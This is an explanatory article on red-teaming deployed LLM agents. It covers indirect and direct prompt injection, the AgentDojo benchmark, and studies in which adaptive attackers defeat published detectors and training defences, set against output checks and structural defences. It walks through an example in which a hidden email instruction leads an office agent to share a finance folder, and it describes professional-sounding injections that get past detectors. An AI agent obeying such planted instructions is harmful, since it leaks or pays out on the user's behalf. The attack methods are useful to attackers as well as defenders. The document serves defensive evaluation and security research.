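# Red-Teaming Deployed LLM Agents: What the Tests Cover and What Defences Can Replace

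## What does it mean to red-team an LLM agent?

Red-teaming an LLM agent means attacking it, with permission, to find out how it fails. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that does more than write text. It carries out tasks by calling software tools that, for example, search an inbox, move a file or make a payment. Many agents also read text that strangers can write, such as incoming email or web pages, where an attacker can place instructions. A red team tests whether such instructions, or a hostile user, can make the agent do something harmful.

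Organisations usually deploy agents with defences, some of which have done well in tests. Those results may not carry over to another organisation's agent, because the outcome of an attack depends on the deployed configuration: the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, data sources and defences. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks.

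### The agent loop

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes an agent as a program that prompts a model, acts on the output (for instance by running a function the model selected) and puts the result into the model's next prompt. The program repeats this loop until the model gives a final answer.

An invented office assistant that works for one employee can serve as an example. It reads four kinds of content that outsiders can write: email, shared documents, calendar invitations and web pages. It can take five actions with real consequences: send email, share files, change calendar events, delete files and pay invoices. Real organisations are considering similar agents. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (August 2026) uses a company agent that handles email, meetings and payments as its motivating case.

 

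Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from the cleaning firm. The software sends the model that request with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each tool. The model responds with a call to the email search tool. The software runs the search and adds the message it finds to the prompt as text. The model takes the amount and account number from that text and calls the payment tool. The confirmation comes back as more text, and the model writes a short reply to the employee.

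### One stream of text

By now the prompt contains text from the developer, the employee and the cleaning firm, one after another. The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and predicts the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that nothing inside the model separates data from instructions. Developers can put labels around the email, but the model receives those labels as part of the same sequence.

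Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by setting the structure of the command before any user's text goes in, so the database never treats that text as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this method does not carry over to LLMs, because natural language lacks the kind of grammar that lets a parser tell code from data in SQL, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

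Now suppose the employee asks the agent to summarise the morning's email and add any new meetings to the calendar. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction to share the finance folder with an outside address. The email tool returns this message along with the others. If the model follows the instruction, it calls the file-sharing tool, which runs with the employee's permissions, and then continues with the summary. The outsider now has access to the folder, but the employee sees only a tidy summary and a correct calendar.

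The misled model could cause a leak only because it had the sharing tool. If the same assistant could only read email, it might have produced a false summary or one containing a malicious link (an example Bullwinkel and colleagues use), but the employee would still have had to click the link. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its own. Narisetty and colleagues therefore call injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

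### Injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It is indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads while working, as with the finance folder. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on systems of the time, including Bing's chat. The attacker didn't need access to the application and only had to leave text where the application was likely to retrieve it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses the name "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection.

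In direct injection, the attack is in the user's own message. NIST defines it as the main user supplying instructions alongside more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. For example, an employee might get the office assistant to ignore a spending limit set in its system prompt. The user is also the attacker in a jailbreak, and the two categories overlap. A jailbreak is defined by its aim of getting past restrictions on what the model may produce, such as its refusal to help with a crime.

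People confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish them by whose intent the attacker defeats: in a jailbreak, a user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, a bad actor works against the user. This distinction fits indirect prompt injection best, but even there it is awkward when a user pastes in a stranger's text without realising what it contains, because the text then arrives in the trusted user's message.

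The distinction matters in practice because how well an agent resists hostile users is a poor guide to how well it resists hostile email. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked several agent frameworks both ways in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal. When a third party attacked and the user was honest, attacks succeeded most often against Google's ADK (55.7%). When the user was the attacker, they succeeded most often against a different framework, OpenClaw, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59.6%).

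### Three families of protection

A pattern filter is a fixed rule that blocks text matching listed words, formats or values. For example, a filter on the office assistant could block any outgoing email that contains a string formatted like a card number.

A classifier, also called a detector, is a trained model that labels text as safe or as an attack. It might screen each incoming email before the assistant's own model reads it.

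A structural defence limits what data can influence or which actions can run, and is enforced outside the model. For example, the payment software could refuse to pay anyone who isn't on the company's supplier list, whatever the model requests.

Developers also train models to prioritize a user's instructions over any that appear in data. That training is built into the model version, so a red team tests it as part of the agent.

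### How red-teaming differs from other tests

The term began with military war games and reached AI through cybersecurity (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines red-teaming as taking an adversary's role and methodically testing how safe and secure a system is. However, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research and found it unclear what the term covers or how it relates to the older security practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues for a wider meaning, in which critics also examine governance and question a design before anyone builds it. Such a review may well catch mistakes that no later attack would, but establishing whether a particular email leads an agent to make a payment requires running the attack.

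Red teams for chatbots look for harmful text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from red-teaming an agent, where the team looks for a harmful action, which may take several turns, tools or sessions to bring about. In the finance folder case, a tester who read only the replies would have passed the assistant.

The assistant would also have passed an ordinary functional test. Such a test checks that the assistant does its job on ordinary input, such as using the right invoice and the right amount, when nobody is trying to make it fail.

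A benchmark is a common set of tasks with a common scoring rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks make models easy to compare but measure kinds of harm their designers already had in mind. Red-teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm, or harms specific to one setting. Their example is a model used in one place as a creative writing aid and in another to summarise patient records. The danger is much greater when it summarises patient records, even though its benchmark score is the same in both settings.

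Conventional penetration testing comes closest to red-teaming an agent, since its testers also work with permission and think like attackers. They usually look for flaws in software, networks and credentials, and can generally reproduce and explain what they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a prompt gets a model to produce harmful content once, the team can't be sure how often it would work again or why it worked. Their contrast concerns harmful content, but a model's variability affects prompt injections too. A red team still needs conventional security skills. In one Microsoft operation, the attack on an AI video application exploited an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common media program, and didn't involve tricking the model.

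### Threat models and scores

A threat model specifies what the attacker controls, knows and wants, and what resources they have. For the office assistant, it might describe an attacker who can email the employee but cannot edit internal documents. This attacker knows which tools the assistant has but not its system prompt, wants it to pay a false invoice, and can send up to fifty messages. An attacker who can edit a shared document requires a different test, even if everything else stays the same.

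Researchers differ most in what they assume an attacker knows and how much computing power the attacker can use. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see only its outputs and their probabilities, and those who see only its outputs. They allow all three a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to at least one untrusted channel and knows the defence, but cannot alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. A company might reasonably test against a weaker attacker, provided it reports that choice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that teams behind high-risk deployments record whether the attacker is an insider, which tools are in reach, what social engineering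 the rules allow and what counts as success.

A static test replays a fixed set of attacks written before the defence was examined. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence and to earlier failures. A person or a program can carry out either kind of attack.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what this number estimates. They work with jailbreaks but intend the idea more broadly. Their threat model has three parts, *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*). The rule *s* gives 1 if an attack truly succeeded and 0 if it did not, *D* is the distribution of goals an attacker might have, and *C* covers the conditions, such as resources and information. Testers rarely have *s* itself. They have a judge *J*, which may be a person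 or a program, and a finite sample of *n* attempts:

ASR = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) / *n*

The result estimates the chance of success under *M*, and it is only as reliable as the judge and the sample. A judging rule can be precise and still fail to measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a safety failure. Some studies instead report ASR@*k*, the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the two figures are not interchangeable.

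Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes. Evaluations should report it alongside any ASR, because an office assistant that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

### AgentDojo

Many of the published results come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a public test bed with four simulated environments, each with its own data and tools that read or change those data. A user task is a legitimate request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The tester puts the attack text where a third party could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the agent encounters it while working on the user task. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the environment to check whether each task succeeded. The designers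 avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

Within each environment, every user task meets every injection task, which gives the first version its 629 security cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
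| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The number of combinations has since grown. The US AI Safety Institute extended the test bed for a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900. Comparing scores from different versions therefore requires care.

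Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. In 2024, the models they tested solved fewer than 66% of tasks with no attack present, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Those numbers are now dated, but it is still useful to know that the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's, so a low ASR can be a sign that a model lacks capability.

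The office assistant's work spans three of these environments, with email, calendar and files in Workspace, web pages in Slack and payments in Banking. Each of the 629 cases stays within one environment, so none tests an attack that starts in an email and ends in a payment.

Researchers also disagree about whether AgentDojo is static. Its designers call it dynamic because the data change as the agent works and anyone can add new attacks. Chen and colleagues call it static and describe its injections as instructions appended to tool outputs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the injections as set inside realistic content, which is closer to the original design. Narisetty and colleagues also call AgentDojo static, but because researchers who test defences on it mostly run a fixed set of injections. AgentDojo can be used for static tests or with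 an adaptive attacker, and a score alone doesn't show which was used.

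## Why does passing a fixed set of attacks say little?

Suppose a supplier offers the office assistant's owner a detector that stopped every attack in a static test. The argument for giving that result little weight has four steps:

1. People build defences with known attacks in view. They train a classifier on those attacks, for example, or adjust the system prompt until the attacks stop working.
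2. A fixed test samples the same known attacks, or close relatives of them.
3. A real attacker responds to the defence. If one email fails, the next one will be different.
4. The score on the fixed test therefore need not bound the attacker's success.

A filter that deletes any email containing the exact text of one of the test's attacks would have an ASR of zero on the test, yet an attacker could get past it by changing a single word. Real defences generalise better than this, but we can't tell how much better from a zero on the test, because this filter would also score zero.

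The two quantities also differ in form. For one attacker's goal, let *s*(*a*) be 1 if attack text *a* works against the defended agent and 0 if it doesn't. The static ASR is the average of *s*(*a*₁), …, *s*(*a*ₙ) over the test's fixed list of *n* attacks.

An adaptive attacker with *k* attempts needs only one of them to work:

adaptive success = max(*s*(*b*₁), …, *s*(*b*ₖ))

An attacker chooses each text after seeing what happened to the earlier ones. The average success rate of the attacks on a fixed list doesn't limit how well the attacker's best text will work, unless there is reason to think the attacker's texts will resemble those on the list.

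### Which step can a defender dispute?

A defender can reject the third step by saying that the relevant attackers don't adapt. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave on injected content as they would on the clean version. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. Their threat model covers only attacks chosen independently of the defended model, so they make no claim about attackers who adapt. This position is coherent and fits an attacker who plants the same text on thousands of web pages and waits for any agent to read it. It fits less well for an assistant that can pay invoices, because one success might justify weeks of attempts.

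The first step is also open to dispute, because some defences don't depend on recognising attacks. For example, the wording of an email doesn't affect the payment software's supplier list. But there is evidence that defences that do inspect the text rely on familiar patterns. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others, even when no one has adapted the attacks to those defences.

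### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues put the argument to the test in October 2025, in a paper that later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences, which fall into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds an optimised prompt meant to stop jailbreaks.
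- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- **Detectors.** The four are Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If both runs make the same tool call, it concludes that the call came from an injection.

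Each attacker repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack, but the attackers had access to different information. The gradient-based attacker needed access to the model's internals, and the team used it only against RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that the team trained during the attack. It received the defended system's outputs, the methods section of the defence's paper and, for most targets, a score based partly on the probabilities that the target model assigned to the desired text.

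The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It received the agent's outputs and the confidence score of any detector in place. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, but nobody told them which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

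The original papers for most of the 12 defences reported near-zero attack success rates (ASRs). On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had ASRs as low as 1%, but the search attacker raised both above 95% and raised MetaSecAlign's from 2% to 96%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, attacks succeeded against three of the detectors in at least 90% of scenarios and against PIGuard in 71%. When MELON protected Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded in 76% of scenarios if the attacker knew nothing about the defence and in 95% if the attacker knew its design and implementation. In tests outside AgentDojo, the reinforcement-learning attacker reached an ASR of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

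Those headline figures depend on the model behind the defence. The paper's appendix gives results for several models, two of which appear here, with percentages rounded:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Static ASR | Search ASR | GPT-5 Mini: utility | Static ASR | Search ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 72 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 76 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 75 | 0 | 69 |
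| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 42 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 54 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 77 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 66 | 0 | 71 |

GPT-5 Mini with no defence had a 0% attack success rate against static attacks, but the search attacker broke it in 75% of scenarios. A supplier could attach any defence product to that model, run AgentDojo's standard attack and truthfully report that no attack succeeded.

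The table also shows that some defences lowered the ASR. PIGuard reduced the search ASR on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, although utility fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences added no robustness. That holds for Gemini but is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 Mini results, where the ASR was 47% with Spotlighting and 75% without it. They expect that a larger budget would produce a high ASR on GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test one.

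As a group, human attackers did better than the search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it counts a success by any of hundreds of people but gives the search only one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

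The study has limits that matter when choosing defences. The team mostly tested defences one at a time. They report that attacks also beat stacked detectors, but a company might combine a detector with spending limits and a person who approves payments. They deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to the detector's scores. Where they could, they followed each defence's own evaluation method, so they warn against ranking the defences by these numbers.

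The 12 defences also did not include designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before reading any untrusted text. The team left these out because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. Narisetty and colleagues have since proposed a protocol for testing such designs against an attacker who knows the policy.

### More attempts, or better ones?

The search attacker had up to 800 queries per scenario, while the static test used a single attack template. The number of attempts alone could therefore explain the gap between their scores. If so, a tester could get much the same result by running a longer fixed list. Two other studies help to separate the effect of making more attempts from the effect of adapting them.

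The earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing and fine-tuning. It used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a simulated benchmark, and gave the attacker full access to the agent's model and the defence. The attack success rate ended up above 50% against every defence. The agents ran on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, small models from before 2025, so the rates themselves are out of date.

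Their comparison of two kinds of optimised attack is still useful. They optimised the text of one kind against an agent with no defence, and the text of the other with the defence in place. Against the Llama agent protected by paraphrasing, the first kind succeeded in 8% of cases and the second, adapted kind in 54%. For a filter that removes improbable-looking text, the figures were 22% and 61%. One detector flagged 61% of the benchmark's original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the Llama agent.

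Much newer models appear in a benchmark from the 2026 ICML conference. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, wrote 21 scenarios in which a model plays a role such as expense reviewer or coding assistant. A second model attacks it for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the earlier replies, but the defender starts each round afresh and remembers nothing. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests. The share of contests that the attacker won grew with the number of rounds allowed:

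| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the later version of the paper. The abstract on the conference site gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, the cutoff the team had chosen to limit cost.

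Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios to test whether memory mattered. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none of 36. The sample is small, and two of the 13 wins are arguable, but the results suggest that the attacker had to learn from the defender's replies, not just keep trying.

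The benchmark has no real tools, so a "success" means forbidden output rather than an actual payment or deleted file. Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender also had only five contests. The results depend heavily on the attacker. Against the Opus defender, Opus won 15 of 105 contests as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 3. A better attacker might raise an adaptive score, so that score isn't an upper bound either.

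### Is the attacker unrealistically well informed?

Defenders can reasonably reply that a stranger who emails the office assistant can't see a detector's confidence score and probably hasn't read its source code. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design, a convention that dates back to an 1883 treatise on military ciphers. The convention doesn't describe a typical attacker and isn't meant to. It reflects the view that a defence that works only while it stays secret will stop working when the secret gets out.

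*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker much less information. The attacker starts from published attacks and a general knowledge of the kinds of defence in use. It then learns only how often each planted text succeeded, not which defence the agent has, what the user asked for or how the agent responded. A real thief could learn as much by counting the payments that arrive. A language model uses those counts to improve the text over six rounds for each target.

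Even so, the attacks often got through. On GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, the ASR against PIGuard rose from 0% under the fixed attack to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. On the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ASR against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. So a poorly informed attacker can beat some defences that pass a fixed test, but how often depends heavily on the model. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of only 0.3% under the fixed attack, so any defence would have looked excellent on it.

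The failure rate also depended on the user's request. PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini failed in 17.3% of cases when the user spelled out the whole task. It failed in 54.2% when the actions depended on outside content, for example when the user asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list, where an injection can pass as another item.

Much of the disagreement about realism comes from confusing whether an attacker can break a system with how often attackers will. Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether an attacker can, and a strong attacker is the right choice for that. Their search ASR is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 queries worked, so it doesn't estimate the share of malicious emails that will succeed.

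In one scenario of their human competition, with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked against MELON. The search attacker still broke MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 89% of scenarios, so the low rate may be reassuring only about casual attempts. Even for those it isn't a forecast, because the competition's rates mix experts with beginners and with people who submitted the same thing over and over. In another scenario, with PromptGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with the defence (23.8%) than without it (9.3%).

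Against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios, and in half of those it needed 46 queries or fewer. By a rough calculation, an attacker who can send the office assistant fifty messages would succeed in about 35% of scenarios or more, if they got the same feedback as the search did. Someone sending email would see far less, so the true figure is probably lower, unless the attacker can rehearse on a copy of the system. The filter and model for that copy wouldn't be hard to get, since PIGuard is public and anyone can pay to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

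No benchmark can predict how often attackers will break a defence in use, because that depends on how many people try, what they stand to gain and how soon someone notices. If one false invoice could cost the company a lot of money, whether an attacker can break the defence at all matters most. If the harm is a wrong calendar entry that takes a minute to fix, how often attackers break the defence may matter more.

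### Defences that survive

Testing with adaptive attackers is useful to a buyer because some defences hold up against them. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to what the user's request calls for, kept the success rate of adaptive attacks to 7.7%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but with an output check written in ordinary application code, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

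A trained defence has also done well. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) first compared seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, so this selection may explain part of the gap.

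They argue that the existing defences fail because they check whether a text looks like an injection, and an attacker can reword the text so that it doesn't. Their method, RETA, trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's task. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against RETA.

That is much better evidence than a zero on a fixed list of attacks, but it comes from the people who designed the defence. Image recognition research gives a reason for caution. Ma and colleagues recall a 2020 study in which researchers broke thirteen defences that had already been through adaptive tests. RETA's result will be stronger evidence once outsiders have tried to break the defence and failed.

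### What fixed tests are good for

A static test is informative when the agent fails it. If a published attack gets the office assistant to share the finance folder, no adaptive attack is needed to show that the agent is vulnerable. Fixed attacks are also fairly similar to those used by opportunists, who copy what they find online. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are useful in practice against such people, and testing a detector on current published attacks can measure directly how useful it is.

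Fixed tests are also cheap and easy to repeat, so they are good for catching regressions, where a change to the agent brings back an old weakness. A company can run the same attacks after every change to the model, instructions or tools, but it couldn't hold a competition with 500 entrants each time.

Jain and colleagues took the message sequences from 62 successful attacks and replayed each one three times against each of the three models. The sequences succeeded again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked on. About a third of these trials failed even though nobody had fixed anything, so a tester should run each attack several times before calling a weakness closed.

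Against the other two models, the same sequences worked in only 11.8% of trials. If the office assistant's owner switches to a new model and the old attacks stop working, that is most likely because they were written for the old model. The list then needs new attacks from an attacker who has worked on the new model.

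## What can pattern filters and classifiers stop?

A pattern filter applies a fixed rule, so the same text always gets the same result. But whoever writes the rule has to know in advance what to look for, such as a particular password or a payment above a set amount.

A trained classifier can flag text that nobody described in advance. It scores each new text by how likely it is to be an attack. The agent's owner sets a threshold, and the software treats any text above it as an attack. Some developers skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model with a few labelled examples. Such a detector may return a verdict and a rough confidence level instead of a score.

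### Where a filter can sit

Either kind of filter can check text at four points in the agent's work:

| Position | What the filter reads | Possible use in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The employee's request | Catch an employee trying to get round the spending limit |
| Tool output | An email, document, invitation or web page, before the model reads it | Catch an email that tells the assistant to share a folder |
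| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and settings, before the call runs | Hold an outgoing email that contains a card number |
| Final answer | The reply to the employee | Remove a link to an unknown website |

A filter's position determines which attacks it could stop. When the outsider's email got the assistant to share the finance folder, both the employee's request and the final summary were harmless, so only a filter on tool output or proposed tool calls could have prevented the leak.

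Anthropic uses classifiers at both of those points in auto mode, a setting that lets its Claude agent take most actions without asking for approval. One classifier scans what the tools return. If any text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the software passes it on with a warning to treat it as suspect. A warning does less damage than a block when the classifier flags harmless text, but it leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. A second classifier judges each proposed action before it runs.

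### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the office assistant reads 100,000 documents, 10 of which contain injections. If its classifier catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, it will raise 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be real, because harmless documents far outnumber those with injections.

In general, if π is the share of documents that contain an injection, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

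share of alarms that are real = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

When injections are rare, the false-alarm rate *f* matters much more than the detection rate *t*. Perfect detection would add only one real alarm in this example. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 11,000. That is hard to achieve in an office, where ordinary email is full of instructions, such as a supplier asking for payment by Friday or a colleague asking for a file.

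The owner can lower the threshold to catch more attacks. If this raises the detection rate to 99% and the false alarm rate to 5%, the classifier catches about one more injection but raises about 4,000 more false alarms. If the software blocks whatever the classifier flags, the assistant loses 5,000 harmless documents. Assuming false alarms are independent, the chance that a task drawing on 20 documents loses none of them falls from 82% (0.99²⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰).

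Real losses can be as large, since PIGuard nearly halved the utility of one agent that Nasr and colleagues tested. An owner who finds that unacceptable will probably raise the threshold or have the software send alerts instead of blocking, and then someone has to read the alerts.

### Checking for a known secret

The output check from the previous section, which let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, is a pattern filter. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), a team from the testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, played both the chatbot and the attacker. The attacker sent ten messages a round, and the team ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

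Each secret that appeared in a reply added 0.3 to a leak score, and copied instructions or the chatbot's name added smaller amounts. The longer tests ran until the score reached 0.9 or the attacker had used 500 rounds:

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter and LLM classifier on the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's input as data | 84 |
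| System prompt given priority over user input | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output check | Not reached |
| All of these together | Not reached |

The undefended chatbot revealed all its secrets within the first 25 rounds. The ninth configuration combined all the defences except the output check, and 23 of 5,000 attacks on it caused a leak. The highest score among these was 0.1, too low for even one complete secret.

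The filter on the user's input failed before any other defence, although it combined fixed patterns with a classifier. The output check had a much easier task. It blocked any reply that contained a string from the system prompt, and arguments that persuade the model have no effect on a string comparison. The developers also had only a few strings to check for and knew all of them.

Still, the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team scored leaks with the same kind of string matching that the filter used. The filter would have blocked almost anything the scorer could count. A reply that paraphrased the instructions or encoded a secret would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. The team acknowledges this gap, and the number of such replies is unknown. The total number of attacks is also unclear. The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in all,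 so the 15,000 may be the figure for each of the two configurations with an output check. Swept AI sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

### Why harmful intent is harder

A classifier that reads only the text of an email has to give identically worded emails the same score, however well its developers trained it. For example, an email with new bank details for the cleaning firm is harmless if the firm has changed banks but an attack if a thief wrote it, and the wording can be identical. Telling the two apart requires information from elsewhere, such as a phone call to the firm.

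An agent can also do harm without repeating a secret. When the office assistant shares the finance folder, the tool call contains a folder name and an email address, and either could appear in a legitimate call. The chatbot in the April study had no tools and read no outside content, so its results don't cover this case.

Filters can help with narrower tasks. The owner of the office assistant could use an output check to keep the payment system's password out of outgoing email. The check would have to cover every other channel the assistant can use to send data, including shared files and calendar invitations, and it would still miss an encoded copy of the password. It would do little to protect the contents of the finance folder, because a summary can reveal them without copying a sentence.

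### Injections in professional language

Many detectors look for text that sounds like a command to an AI system, but attackers don't need to write that way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with a plausible story.

*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) tested a detector on two kinds of injection. Pai wrote 45 tasks, each with a short financial, legal or general document and a wrong conclusion that an attacker would want the agent to reach. The first kind of injection used familiar override commands. For the second, a language model read the document and wrote a passage in the same professional register that led to the attacker's conclusion. The detector was a language model that had seen three labelled override attacks and two clean documents.

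With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the detector caught 93.8% of the override commands but only 9.7% of the camouflaged passages. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, it caught 100% of the override commands and 55.6% of the camouflaged passages. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, caught only 11.1% of the override commands and none of the camouflaged passages. Its low rate on override commands is unsurprising because Meta trained it to recognise content such as violence and hate speech.

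A lower threshold would not have helped much. Of the 122 camouflaged passages that the Llama detector missed, it labelled 118 as clean with high confidence. The detector is a language model that rated its own confidence on a three-step scale, so a trained classifier with a numerical score might leave more room to adjust the threshold.

Pai then added one camouflaged example from each field to the detector's prompt. Detection rose from 54.8% to 90.4% with Gemini but only from 11.1% to 19.4% with Llama. The starting figures differ slightly from those of the main experiment. The Gemini result is encouraging, but the added examples were the same type as the test attacks, and an attacker who found out about the update could try something else.

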